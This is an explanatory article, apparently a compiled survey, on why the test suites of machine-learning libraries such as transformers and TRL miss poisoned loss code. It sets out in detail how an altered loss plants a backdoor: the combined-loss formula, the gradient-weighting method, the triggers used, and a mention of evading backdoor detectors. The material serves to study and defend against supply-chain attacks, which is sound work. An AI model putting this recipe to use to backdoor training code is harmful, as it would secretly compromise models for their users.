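# Why output-shape tests and basic functionality tests miss poisoned machine-learning library code

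## Training code, its tests and the attacker who changes the code

Machine-learning libraries provide ready-made code for building and training models. PyTorch and TensorFlow supply the basic operations. Libraries such as transformers, fairseq and fast.ai build on PyTorch and add whole models and training routines for text or images. People who train models write little of this code themselves, and nobody could read all of it. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) took 48 widely used open-source projects and traced every package they depend on, directly or indirectly. The total was 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code.

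Developers check training code mainly with automated tests. In machine-learning libraries, many of these tests verify only that the code runs, that its output has the right dimensions, and that a small model learns something. Such tests catch many accidental errors, but they are much less effective against an attacker who alters the code so that models trained with it work normally until they receive an input with a feature the attacker chose. The hidden behaviour is usually called a backdoor, and the feature that activates it is called a trigger. Library code altered to plant a backdoor is called poisoned code.

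### One training step

A model is a function with a large number of adjustable parameters, its weights, which the literature writes together as θ. Training repeats one short procedure thousands or millions of times. PyTorch's *Optimizing Model Parameters*, an official tutorial, shows the procedure on a small model that sorts pictures of clothing into ten classes. A single training step runs like this:

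1. The code takes a batch from the training data: 64 pictures, x, with their correct labels, y.
2. In the forward pass the model computes its predictions, model(x), which here are ten scores for each picture.
3. A loss function L compares the predictions with the labels and returns one number for the batch, loss = L(model(x), y). The worse the predictions, the higher the number.
4. The library works backwards through the computation and finds, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. These values together are the gradient, g.
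5. The optimiser moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version θ becomes θ − ηg, where η is the learning rate, 0.001 in the tutorial.

The first loss the tutorial prints is 2.298. A model that assigned equal probability to all ten classes would have a loss of ln 10, about 2.303, so the untrained model's performance is close to chance. After ten passes through the 60,000 training pictures, about 9,400 steps, the average loss on separate test pictures is 0.784 and the model classifies 70.3% of them correctly.

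Steps 4 and 5 have no separate specification of the task. They reduce whatever quantity step 3 returned. If the loss code returns something other than the error on the user's task, the gradient code and the optimiser will reduce that instead, even though both work correctly.

In the tutorial, the user writes the loop, arranges the model's layers and picks settings such as the learning rate and the batch size. The library provides the layers themselves, the data loader, the loss function, the gradient computation and the optimiser, and the user runs the last two with one line each. Higher-level libraries provide more of the training code. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) point out in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* that fairseq and fast.ai keep their loss computations in separate modules, while transformers computes the loss inside the model's forward pass. A user of transformers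 can train a model without seeing the line that computes the loss.

The loss modules in fairseq and fast.ai receive the model itself along with the inputs and labels, whereas the tutorial's loss function receives only predictions and labels. Code in those modules can therefore run the model again on other inputs.

### Unit tests, oracles and continuous integration

A unit test is a short program that runs one small piece of another program on a prepared input and checks the result with an assertion, a statement that must be true for the test to pass. Every assertion relies on some source of knowledge about what the right result is, and software engineers call that source the test oracle.

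Cross-entropy is the standard loss function for classification. If a model gives three classes scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct, the cross-entropy loss is −ln(e² / (e² + e + 1)), or about 0.408. A developer can work this out by hand and assert that the function returns 0.408, within a small tolerance for rounding. The hand calculation is the oracle. A shape test asserts only that the function returns a single number and not, say, a list of three. Its oracle is the knowledge that a batch should produce one loss. The correct value of 0.408 passes this test, but so would 0, 7 or −3. A smoke test checks even less, since it runs the function and passes unless the program crashes.

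A strong test is easy to write for one formula but hard to define for a training run, because nobody knows the right final weights before training. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov add that results on graphics processors vary with the hardware and with randomness in the system, which makes it awkward to assert exact values. Developers therefore use weaker tests, such as comparing the result with one saved from an earlier version, within a generous tolerance, or checking that the loss goes down.

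Faults in machine-learning code often give wrong results without a crash or an error message, which makes weak oracles a bigger problem. Such a fault is called a silent error, and only an assertion about values or behaviour can expose it. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, a mismatched component in ordinary software tends to produce an error message that points to the fault, whereas an AI system keeps running and returns plausible results.

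Continuous integration (CI) automatically runs the tests on every proposed change to the code. On a site such as GitHub, a contributor submits a change, a server runs the test suite, and the maintainers see whether it passed before they accept or reject the change. CI makes sure that nobody forgets to run the tests, but it doesn't change what they check, so a suite of shape tests still checks only shapes.

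### What makes a model backdoored

A backdoored model answers ordinary inputs correctly about as often as a properly trained model does, but it gives the attacker's chosen answers on inputs that contain the trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov write the backdoored model as θ*, with θ*(x) = y for an ordinary input x and θ*(x*) = y* for an input x* with the trigger, where y* is the attacker's label.

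Real models meet both requirements only approximately, so researchers measure two rates. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) defines clean accuracy as the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs with the trigger added that the model assigns to the attacker's class. A successful backdoor has a high attack success rate and leaves clean accuracy close to that of a clean model.

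Unlike plain sabotage, a backdoor must leave the model's normal accuracy intact. Sabotage lowers accuracy, and the user notices. Nearly every user measures accuracy on data held back from training, and a backdoor also passes this check. As Gao and colleagues explain, the held-back data do not contain the secret trigger, so the backdoor stays inactive. Some triggers do turn up in ordinary data, but measured accuracy may still barely change. If one test input in a thousand contains the trigger and the model gets every such input wrong, measured accuracy falls by a tenth of a percentage point.

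Definitions of a backdoor differ in how much they allow the attacker. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that matches the clean model on ordinary inputs and returns one fixed result on every input with the trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's definition is wider. It lets the attacker's output depend on the input, so that the trigger switches the model to a second task, provided that this task has the same set of possible outputs as the main task (the one the user is training for). It also includes triggers that the attacker doesn't have to add to the input. A trigger can be a pattern of pixels, which somebody has to put into the picture, or a person's name in a film review, which any reviewer might write. A trigger of the second kind has to be rare, because the two tasks require different outputs wherever it occurs.

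The wider definition is better for judging tests. A checker designed for Li and colleagues' kind of backdoor searches a model for a small patch that forces every picture into the same class, so it can miss a backdoor that is triggered by a name or adds a second task.

### Poisoned code, poisoned data, tampered models and malware

Poisoning the code is one of several ways to backdoor a model. The best-known way is to poison the data. The attacker adds crafted examples to the training set, such as pictures with a small mark and a false label, and a model trained on them with unaltered code learns to associate the two. This requires some influence over the data, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that an attacker has none where an organisation generates its own data, say from secured cameras. Data poisoning also leaves evidence, because the bad examples remain in the dataset, where anyone can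 inspect them.

An attacker can also change a finished model's weights, or train a model with a backdoor from the start, and then offer it for download. This threatens people who use the model or build on it, but not those who train their own from scratch.

Poisoned code can create a backdoor during training even if the user has clean data and private machines and downloads no model. Gao and colleagues divide backdoor attacks into six groups by where the attacker gets in: code, outsourced training, pretrained models, data collection, training shared among many participants, and tampering after a model is in use. They judge that code poisoning requires the least access and could affect the most victims.

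*Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning* (2024) uses "malicious code poisoning" more broadly, for any harmful code that someone stealthily adds to the training process, including code that leaks the user's data. It gives TensorFlow's `train_step` function as a likely target.

Compromised packages can also carry ordinary malware, which is a different problem. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) cites a compromised PyTorch dependency that let attackers take SSH keys, which grant access to remote machines. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an early-2026 release of the LiteLLM package that stole cloud credentials. They call that release "backdoored" in the older sense of software with a hidden harmful function, not in the sense of a model that has learned harmful behavior.

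Credential theft is much easier to detect than a planted backdoor. Stolen credentials have to leave the machine, so a sandbox (an enclosure that restricts what a program can reach) or a network monitor could catch the transfer. Code that plants a backdoor needs no network connection or private files. It does arithmetic on arrays of numbers, as ordinary training code does. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes a related attack, in which altered model code causes a language model to memorise secrets from its training data. The paper likewise notes that sandboxes and package verification do not check the array operations a program is allowed to perform. Training on one's own machine therefore offers no protection if the code comes from an untrusted source.

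### What the code-only attacker can see

In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's "blind" attack, the attacker changes only the code that computes the loss, not the optimiser, model architecture or learning rate. The attacker knows the task, the likely architectures and the general kind of data. The kind of data matters when choosing a trigger, because a white pixel would work poorly in photographs of the Arctic. The attacker does not know the actual training data or the settings of the run, cannot watch the code execute, and never receives the resulting model.

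While the attacker's code runs, it has access to the model, the current batch and the labels, as any loss computation would, but the attacker does not. The code can compute gradients but cannot apply them to the weights, because it has no access to the optimiser, so it can influence training only through the loss it returns. The attacker has to write the code without knowing any of the values it will process, and cannot adjust it once it is in use or measure how well it worked on a particular victim's model. These limits make the attack harder, but they did not prevent the backdoors from working in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiments, and an attacker can test the code beforehand on similar public data.

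An attacker may not need to break in to get the change accepted. *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* (2024) assumes an attacker who poses as an ordinary developer in a project with dozens of contributors and frequent updates. This attacker also cannot see the training run, which the user may even carry out in a secure environment, but can change the model's structure as well as the loss. The attacker has a different aim, which is to make it easier to find out whose records were in the training data. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026) assumes an attacker with more access, who can read the finished weights. The altered code, hidden in places such as data loaders and initialisation routines, writes private training data into the weights, and the attacker later extracts it. This attack fails without access to the weights, whereas a backdoor only needs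 someone to present the trigger to the model. If the trigger occurs naturally, that can be someone the attacker doesn't know.

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), list six capabilities that an attacker on predictive AI (systems that classify or estimate) may have. One is "source code control", under which the attacker "might modify the source code of the ML algorithm", such as the random number generator or third-party libraries. The list for generative AI has four capabilities and does not include source code control. But nothing in the taxonomy suggests that the training code of language models is any safer, and it warns that AI inherits the weaknesses of the ordinary software supply chain.

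Poisoned code has no category of its own in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. The glossary puts changes to the training process under "model poisoning", together with attacks on the weights. Other taxonomies cover conventional cyberattacks, presumably including credential theft. Vassilev and colleagues say that an attacker can plant a backdoor through source code control, "particularly when training is outsourced", but the blind attacker does not need training to be outsourced. They also say that protecting against someone who controls the training code "remains challenging", and that the randomness of machine learning makes it harder to use the methods that verify other kinds of program.

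### What a passing test establishes

A passing test shows only that the program satisfied certain assertions on certain inputs, in the environment where the test ran. Inferring that the code is also free of accidental faults is often fair, because programmers make mistakes without regard to the tests, and many of those mistakes will break something that a test asserts. An attacker, however, can read an open-source library's test suite, run it privately and repeatedly, and submit only a version that passes. Li and colleagues expect unit tests to miss a poisoned loss computation because the attacker designs it to preserve normal training behaviour, which is most of what such tests could observe. Before treating a passing suite as evidence against poisoned code, a reviewer therefore has to ask which properties its assertions establish, and whether a program that trains a second, hidden task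 could also have them.

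## What the test suites of popular libraries check

In the 2021 conference version of their paper, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov named fairseq, transformers and fast.ai as the three most popular PyTorch repositories on GitHub. They wrote that the test cases in all three checked only the shape of the loss, not its value. By comparison, many codebases outside machine learning had extensive test suites. Developers had copied the three repositories thousands of times, often into private projects, and it was unclear how carefully anyone reviewed those copies.

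The observation is a single sentence in a five-year-old paper about attacks, and no count of tests supports it. Transformers is the obvious library to check to see whether it still holds. *Transformers v5*, a December 2025 announcement by Hugging Face, which maintains the library, reports more than three million installs a day and over 400 model architectures. Other projects treat its model definitions as the standard, so a fault in one can spread to those projects. The documentation for version 5.15 describes the test suite in detail, but development continues quickly, and Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) dates version 5.22 to 29 October 2026.

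### The tests every Transformers model gets

Someone who adds a model to Transformers writes only a few lines of test code. The model's test class inherits the rest from mixins, which are ready-made bundles of tests. According to Hugging Face's *Writing model tests*, this gives each model more than 100 tests.

Most of these tests use a very small version of the model with random weights, so that each test finishes in seconds on an ordinary processor. A helper class builds this model and gives it random inputs, including the labels and the integers that stand for words.

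A model usually has several task heads, final layers that each turn the model's internal numbers into answers for one task, such as a class for each sentence or for each word. For every head, the test creates the model, runs a forward pass and asserts the shape of the output. With four input sentences and three classes, the test passes if the output is a 4-by-3 array of scores, whatever the scores are.

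An untrained classifier with k classes should start with a loss near ln k, as the clothing classifier in PyTorch's tutorial did, and a test could check this with little extra work. The test pattern that Hugging Face recommends to contributors doesn't include this check. One reason to check only shapes is that random weights and labels make the exact loss hard to predict.

Another test, on by default, checks that every parameter receives a gradient. It catches a layer accidentally disconnected from the computation, but misses gradients of the wrong size or direction. Developers turn it off, with one line in the model's own test file, for some models, such as mixture-of-experts models, where each input goes through only some of the sub-networks and the others get no gradient.

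Some of the shared tests do compare numbers. In an older copy of the suite, Hugging Face's *test modeling common*, the save-and-load test runs a model, saves it to disk, reloads it, runs it again on the same input and asserts that no output has changed by more than 0.00001. Before comparing, it replaces every undefined value ("not a number", as from 0/0) with zero, so a model that returned only undefined values would pass. The text-generation tests similarly compare one model's outputs under two procedures that should agree. SemanticDiff's *Improve `has_similar_generate_outputs` assertions*, a change from early 2026, gives their tolerance as 0.00001 too.

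These tolerances are strict, but both numbers in each comparison come from the same code. If the forward pass is wrong in the same way before and after saving, the two outputs still agree. These tests check only that the outputs are consistent, so they are good at finding a weight that the save routine left out, but they don't check whether the model computes the right thing.

### The overfitting test

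The largest change since 2021 is a test that trains a model. Hugging Face describes it as "overfitting on a small batch", which means training the model on the same few examples until it has memorised them. Even a tiny model should be able to do this, but it usually can't if the loss code, the gradient computation or the optimiser is broken. One test therefore exercises all five parts of a training step together.

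Pull request 42597 added the test in about December 2025. SemanticDiff's *test ci training for text model only*, which reproduces the commit message, lists one assertion on the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) and another on text that the model generates. Both make sense for a model that has memorised its batch, because its loss can't fall much further, so its gradient is small, and it should be able to reproduce the examples. The message also records that the developers loosened a threshold "a bit", loosened one again but reverted that change, and skipped one model, BLT, "until it get fixed".

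The best evidence that the overfitting test is worth having comes from BLT (Byte Latent Transformer), a language model that reads raw bytes instead of word pieces. The follow-up change, listed on SemanticDiff as *Fix BLT training_ci overfit test*, at first adjusted BLT's thresholds, but later restored the defaults and gave the model its own weight initialisation, the rule for choosing weights before training. It also fixed how another model, RecurrentGemma, generated text from its cache after overfitting. A test that checked only output shapes would not have caught BLT's problem, because badly chosen starting weights still produce arrays of the right size.

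The assertions still check the outcome of training, not the loss on any particular batch. A model can reach a low loss in more than one way, and the loss can also fall when it includes a second task.

Coverage also varies by type of model. Hugging Face offers three base classes for model tests, and only the one for causal language models, which predict the next word from the words before it, includes the overfitting test. The classes for vision-language and audio-language models omit it. For other models, such as those that only encode text, contributors choose from a list of five mixins that includes the training mixin. If someone altered the loss of a vision-language model, the default tests would therefore not train that model.

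Transformers also has tests for its Trainer, the class that runs the training loop for the user, and some of these predate the overfitting test. GitLink's *test trainer* mirrors an older version of the test file. Its setup trains a regression model with two parameters, a and b, and stores the result. Later tests train the same model in some other way and assert that a and b come out the same. These tests check the values of trained weights, which is stricter than Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's sentence suggests. But the stored values come from a run of the same code moments earlier, so the tests can miss an error that affects both runs.

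The library's example scripts also have outcome tests. In GitLink's *test pytorch examples*, another mirror, a short training run on a masked-word task must bring perplexity below 42, and one on labelling names in text must reach an accuracy of at least 0.75 and a loss below 0.5. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so the first condition means a loss below ln 42, or about 3.74. These tests improve on the Trainer tests because their expected numbers don't come from the code under test. But they are one-sided, so any result better than the threshold passes, even if it is worse than last month's.

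### Which tests run before a change is accepted

When a contributor opens a pull request to Transformers, the CI system runs the tests that the change could affect. Hugging Face's *Pull request checks* explains that a script traces imports from the changed files to find every test that depends on them. A change to one model's file therefore triggers mainly that model's tests, while a change to a core file such as `modeling_utils.py` triggers the tests of all models. The overfitting test also runs at this stage, in its own job, `tests_training_ci`. According to the commit message, the developers made it run on every model change.

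Other checks at this stage verify formatting, types, naming rules and the signature of each model's `forward` method. One check compares duplicated code. Transformers contains many blocks that developers copied from one model to another, each with a comment naming the original, and the check fails if a copy differs from its original. A developer can then run a repair command that overwrites the copies, which spreads any edit to the original, good or bad, to every copy. The check does not test whether the original is correct.

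Tests that download real model weights or need much computing power are labelled "slow". They run every night, but the ordinary pull request run skips them. Maintainers can also start them on a GPU while reviewing a change, so a slow test may well run before a merge, but only if somebody requests it. This division already existed around the time of the 2021 observation, when Hugging Face's test documentation listed nine CI jobs for each pull request, none of which ran slow tests.

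The slow tests are where a reader will find the comparison with known values that the fast ones lack. The model in Hugging Face's example loads its published weights, reads the words "Hello, world", and returns scores for the next word. The test takes the first three scores at the first position and compares them with three numbers written in the test file. The tolerance has an absolute and a relative part, both 0.0001, so a score passes if

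|actual − expected| ≤ 0.0001 + 0.0001 × |expected|.

For an expected score of −0.9012, this tolerance allows a difference of about 0.00019, so few changes to the forward pass would go undetected. Companion tests have the model continue a sentence by always choosing the most likely next word, and they pass only if the output exactly matches the expected text.

Because results vary with the hardware, the test files may hold one expected text for Nvidia's A10 graphics processor and another for its H100. Maintainers adjust these values where necessary when they add a model. Each value records what the code returned when someone last checked, so if that output was wrong, the expected value is wrong too.

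These tests have a more basic limit against poisoned training code, because they check inference, the use of a finished model. The example, the most exact numerical test in the documentation, switches off gradient computation before it runs the model and supplies no labels. A Transformers model doesn't compute a loss without labels, so the test never runs the line that an attacker targeting the loss would change.

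The 2021 sentence no longer describes Transformers accurately, because the library now runs an overfitting test on every text-model change and has value checks on pretrained models. The sentence's narrow point still mostly holds, since neither the overfitting test nor the nightly inference tests compare the loss on a given batch with a known correct value.

### Trainers that must change the weights

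TRL is Hugging Face's library for further training language models on example answers or on people's preferences between answers. Each of its trainers comes with its own loss, so users rely on TRL for the part of training that poisoned code would target. One of the best-known trainers uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely.

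The DPO tests in an August 2025 version of Hugging Face's *test dpo trainer* copy all the weights and then train the model briefly on a small dataset. They check that the training log contains a training loss and that every array of weights differs from its copy by more than 10⁻¹². Arrays that sum to zero are exempt because some of them never change. The learning rate is 0.9, which is 900 times the rate in PyTorch's tutorial, so a weight with a gradient is very unlikely to stay the same.

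Both assertions are weak. The first passes for any logged loss, and the second passes if the weights change at all, even in the wrong direction. A run that left every weight undefined would satisfy both, because an undefined loss is still a logged value and an undefined weight doesn't count as close to its starting value. The test also takes the type of loss as a parameter and makes the same two assertions for each type. DPO has several published variants with different formulas, and since the test passes for all of them, passing it doesn't show which one the code computed.

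Hugging Face's *test orpo trainer* follows the same pattern for odds ratio preference optimisation, a method related to DPO but with a different loss. The test stores the weights, trains the model, then checks that a loss was logged and that the weights changed.

TRL's developers test other code much more strictly. Before training, a data collator assembles examples of different lengths into one rectangular batch. Hugging Face's *test sft trainer* gives the collator two examples, the sequences 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5. The first token of each belongs to the prompt. The test requires the labels to be exactly −100, 2, 3 and −100, 5, −100, where −100 marks a position that the loss should ignore. A person can work out these labels on paper.

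The collator test would fail if an attacker changed a single label in the batch, but the trainer test would pass even if the attacker replaced the entire loss formula, as long as training ran and the weights changed. Tests seem to be stricter where the right answer is easier to write down, rather than where an error could do more damage. The difference is partly habit, since a loss can also be worked out by hand for a small enough input.

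### Tests that compare the loss itself

Some libraries do check loss values. LitGPT, a library for training and running language models, has a function that computes the cross-entropy loss in chunks to save memory. Its test, a copy of which appears as Hugging Face's *test utils*, computes the loss on the same data both in chunks and all at once, then asserts that the chunked result equals the unchunked result and a baseline. If the baseline comes from separate code, this is the kind of assertion the three repositories of 2021 lacked.

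VeOmni, a library for training large models on many processors, compares losses between training runs that divide the work in different ways. One way splits long inputs between processors, and another places the sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model on different processors. All of them should give the same result as training without the split, apart from rounding. The test in VeOmni's *Testing a New Model for Transformers v5* trains a version of the model with only a few layers for two passes of two steps under each arrangement, then checks that the loss and gradient norm match across all of them within a set tolerance. VeOmni's suite also includes tests on eight graphics processors for saving a training run and for gradient clipping, which limits the size of the gradient.

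This test is much more demanding than TRL's. An error in how the library divides the data or adds up gradients will usually shift the loss by more than rounding does, even within four steps. But the test compares the library's code only with the same code under another arrangement, so it still passes if a change to the loss applies to every arrangement. LitGPT's test covers less of the training step but protects better against a changed formula, because it has a baseline to compare with.

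### What 9,129 projects test

A few well-known libraries may not be typical, and people also train with a great deal of code from smaller projects. *Beyond Accuracy* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest count, covering 9,129 open-source deep-learning projects. The projects came from Papers With Code, a site that links research papers to their code, and all of them used TensorFlow and dated from after 2017. A project counted as tested if it had a Python file with "test" in its name or path. By this rule, 2,878 projects had unit tests and the other 68% had none.

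The true share of projects without tests may be higher. Wang and colleagues warn that their rule could miss some tests, but it can also count files that contain no unit tests, because in deep-learning projects a file called `test.py` often measures a trained model's accuracy on test data. On the other hand, Papers With Code lists mostly research code, and researchers test less than companies whose products depend on the code.

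Wang and colleagues randomly sampled 400 projects that had tests and kept 363 after removing duplicates and archived projects. They estimated coverage from the import statements in the test files, without running any tests. In 56% of the projects, the tests covered fewer than 30% of the files. Only 5% of projects had tests for more than 90% of their files.

They then wrote a program to sort the test files, more than 6,000 of them, by the names of the functions and variables in their assertions. The results were these, with some files in more than one row:

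| What the test file checks | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | 3,467 | 50.3% |
| Whether the code raises the right errors | 1,223 | 17.8% |
| Performance metrics, such as accuracy | 1,005 | 14.6% |
| Configuration | 538 | 7.8% |
| Variables, including weights and gradients | 345 | 5.0% |
| Other | 907 | 13.2% |

The first row covers checks on the shape, type and range of a value, including tests that compare an output with an exact number, so its figure is not the share of shape tests alone. Wang and colleagues' example for a layer is a pure shape test, which asserts that a convolution returns a 2 by 5 by 5 by 4 array, but they don't report how many of the 3,467 files check only shape. The row for variables is more informative, because any check on gradients or weight updates would appear there, and it holds one file in twenty.

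The sorting is approximate. When two of the researchers checked 30 files from each category by hand, the program was right about 89% of the time. For files that could belong to several categories, it found exactly the right set 77% of the time. Errors of that size could noticeably change the figures in the smaller rows but would not reverse the order of the first and the fifth. The choice of TensorFlow is a bigger limitation in 2026, because a count of PyTorch projects might come out differently. Transformers dropped TensorFlow with version 5 and now builds on PyTorch alone.

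More than 70% of the unit tests concerned layers and utility functions such as data loading. Loss functions, optimisers and activation functions (the simple formulas applied inside a layer) had the fewest. Wang and colleagues cite an example of the kind of fault this can miss. A user's classifier for predicting match results reported a loss of 0 and an accuracy of 100% from the start, with no error message. The model had a single output, and the loss function first applied softmax, which scales a model's scores so that they add up to 1. A single score therefore always becomes 1, and −ln 1 is 0. The loss had the right shape on every batch, but a one-line test that it wasn't always zero would have exposed the fault.

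According to Wang and colleagues, developers neglect to test loss functions because most of them call one from an established library and see no need to test it themselves. Developers write a test only when they write a new loss. This is reasonable if the library has checked the values its own loss returns, but TRL's trainer tests show that a popular library may not have done so.

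## How an altered loss computation plants a backdoor

The most direct way to give a model two behaviours is to train it on two tasks at once. Researchers do this in multi-task learning, where one network might learn both to name the objects in a picture and to estimate how far away they are. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's blind attack uses the same idea, but the user knows about only one of the tasks. They posted a first version of the work in May 2020 and published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2021.

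### Why the loss code suits an attacker

To train a model on a second task, code needs examples of that task, their labels, the model and some influence over the weights. Most parts of a training step have only some of these. The data loader handles inputs and labels but usually has no access to the model, and the optimiser has the weights and gradients but not the examples. The loss code has the labels and the model's predictions, and in libraries such as fairseq and fast.ai it also has the model and the inputs, which gives it everything it needs to train the second task.

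The loss computation influences the weights through the number it returns. The rest of the training step adjusts the weights to reduce that number, whatever it measures. PyTorch attaches a record of the operations that produced the number, and the gradient code works backwards through all of them, including any that an attacker added.

Loss functions are also hard to read, and *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* gives this as its reason for attacking the loss. It notes that researchers often write custom losses that perform separate computations on the model, the inputs and the labels, and that a non-expert user can hardly tell whether an unusual piece is there for a good reason. A loss that runs the model twice on each batch isn't suspicious in itself, because adversarial training, a standard way of making models more robust, also runs the model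 on altered copies of the inputs.

### The combined loss

On each batch the altered code computes two losses. The first is the ordinary one, the error on the user's inputs x and labels y:

ℓ_main = L(model(x), y)

For the second, the code makes copies of the inputs, puts the trigger into them to get x*, and replaces the labels with the attacker's labels y*:

ℓ_backdoor = L(model(x*), y*)

It then returns a weighted sum of the two:

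ℓ = α₀ ℓ_main + α₁ ℓ_backdoor, where α₀ + α₁ = 1 and neither weight is negative.

If the main loss on a batch is 0.9, the backdoor loss is 0.4 and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the code returns 0.80. Because the weights add up to 1, the result always lies between the two losses, so it stays on the scale of an ordinary loss.

If g₀ is the gradient of the main loss and g₁ is the gradient of the backdoor loss, the gradient of their weighted sum is α₀g₀ + α₁g₁. Each training step therefore adjusts the model's weights partly for the user's task and partly for the attacker's. After enough steps, the model performs the attacker's task when the trigger is present and the user's task otherwise.

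If the attacker's label y* depends on the input, the code has to compute it. One experiment used pictures of two handwritten digits, where the user wanted the model to read the number and the hidden task was to multiply the digits. The code can compute y* from the user's label. For example, if the user's label is 37, y* is 3 × 7 = 21.

The triggered examples exist only in memory while the training step runs, and never appear in the dataset. The attacker can also use more of them than someone who poisons data. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of backdoor attacks and defences, tested attacks that poisoned between 0.1% and 10% of the training examples. An altered loss can show the model any picture twice, once as the user supplied it and once with the trigger, without removing any correct examples from the main task.

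### Choosing the weights

The difficult part is the balance between the two losses. Both tasks use the same model weights, and a change that helps one can hurt the other. For a small learning rate η, one step changes the main loss by approximately

−η (α₀ g₀·g₀ + α₁ g₀·g₁).

The first product is never negative, so that part of the step lowers the main loss. When the two gradients point in opposing directions, the second product is negative and the backdoor's part of the step raises the main loss.

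For example, suppose a model has two weights, the main-loss gradient is g₀ = (1, 0), and the backdoor-loss gradient is g₁ = (−2, 2). With α₀ and α₁ both set to 0.5, the combined gradient is (−0.5, 1). Its dot product with g₀ is −0.5, so a small gradient descent step raises the main loss while lowering the backdoor loss. This happens because the backdoor gradient is longer than the main one.

A developer who trains openly on two tasks could try several pairs of loss weights and keep the best, but the blind attacker can't. A fixed pair also may not suit the whole run, because the lengths and directions of the gradients change as the model learns.

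Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore have the code calculate the weights during training, with a method from multi-task learning called the multiple gradient descent algorithm. It chooses the α₀ and α₁ that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

minimise ‖α₀g₀ + α₁g₁‖², subject to α₀ + α₁ = 1 and α₀, α₁ ≥ 0.

With two losses the answer has a simple form,

α₀ = (g₁ − g₀)·g₁ / ‖g₁ − g₀‖²,

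with any value below 0 raised to 0 and any value above 1 lowered to 1. For the two gradients above it gives α₀ = 10/13, or about 0.77. The combined gradient becomes roughly (0.31, 0.46), and its product with g₀ and with g₁ is the same, 0.31. A small enough step now lowers both losses, and at the same rate.

The shortest combination of the main-task and backdoor gradients never has a negative dot product with either of them, so a small step along it doesn't improve one task at the other's expense. If its length is zero, no direction improves both losses, and the model has reached a compromise between them. This guarantee covers only small steps on the batch that produced the gradients, and optimisers that rescale each weight's gradient separately weaken it further. But the method needs no knowledge of the user's data or settings.

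In the paper's digit task, the backdoored model read 96.04% of the numbers correctly with calculated weights and 94.48% with fixed weights, which is about 40% more errors. A clean model read 95.8% correctly, so a user who knew roughly what accuracy to expect might have noticed the drop with fixed weights but nothing wrong with calculated ones. This is only one fairly easy task, though, and an attacker who practices on similar public data could probably find better fixed weights.

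### What the backdoored models did

The experiments cover images and text. The table lists the accuracy of a clean model and a backdoored model on the user's task, then the backdoored model's accuracy on the hidden task when the trigger is present.

| User's task | Trigger | Hidden task | Main task, clean → backdoored | Hidden task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects, training from scratch | Pattern of pixels | Always answer "hen" | 65.3% → 65.3% | 99% |
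| Recognise objects, fine-tuning | One pixel | Always answer "hen" | 69.1% → 68.9% | 99% |
| Read two handwritten digits | Pattern of pixels | Multiply the digits | 95.8% → 96.0% | 95% |
| Count faces | Pattern of pixels | Identify particular people | 87.3% → 86.9% | 62% |
| Judge whether a film review is positive | A person's name | Always answer "positive" | 91.4% → 91.3% | 98% |

The object-recognition experiments used ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes, and ResNet18, a standard image network. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained the network from random weights in one experiment. In the others they fine-tuned it, starting from an already trained model and continuing for a few more passes over the data. Most people with modest resources get a good model this way. With fine-tuning, the trigger could be as small as one pixel in a picture of about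 50,000. A trigger designed to work as a physical object in front of the camera also reached 99% accuracy on the backdoor task, while accuracy on the main task fell by less than half a percentage point.

The drops in main-task accuracy are all too small to mean much. On ImageNet's usual test set of 50,000 pictures, an accuracy of 69% has a sampling standard error of about 0.2 points, which is as large as the difference for the single-pixel backdoor. The face-counting model's accuracy dropped by 0.4 points, but it was tested on only about 2,400 pictures, so the standard error is close to 0.7 points. The 0.2-point gain on the digits is no more meaningful. A user who compared only these accuracies would have no good reason to suspect any of the models.

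The face-counting experiment comes closest to giving the model a real second task. The user trains a model to count the people in a photograph, with five outputs for one, two, three, four, and five or more. When the trigger is present, four of the same five outputs each stand for a chosen person, and the fifth means that none of those four people is in the picture. A camera system could therefore recognise specific people while its owner believed that it only counted visitors.

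The accuracy of 62% is well above the 20% expected from guessing evenly among five labels, but too low for dependable identification. The network was small and designed for a different task, and each of the four people appeared in few of the training pictures. The experiment also gives the attacker more information than the other experiments do. To compute the backdoor loss, the code has to know who is in each training picture, and a label such as "three people" doesn't include that. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that the code could read the identity from data stored with the picture or run its own face classifier. A few altered lines would therefore need either identity data in the user's files or a second model hidden in the library.

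In the film-review backdoor, the user trains a language model to classify reviews as positive or negative, and the hidden task is to classify every review that mentions Ed Wood, a director famous for bad films, as positive. During training, the altered code inserts his name into ordinary reviews and labels them positive. The attacker doesn't need to modify any reviews after training, because people who write about Ed Wood include the trigger themselves. The paper shows unmodified negative reviews from the dataset that a clean model classifies correctly and the backdoored model classifies as positive.

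The 98% score somewhat overstates the backdoor's effect, because about half of all reviews are positive and a clean model would already give the attacker's answer for most of those. The backdoor matters only for negative reviews, where it changes the model's answer from usually right to almost always wrong.

The paper also reports that a further term in the loss can help the backdoor get past published backdoor detectors.

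### When the altered code starts, and what it costs

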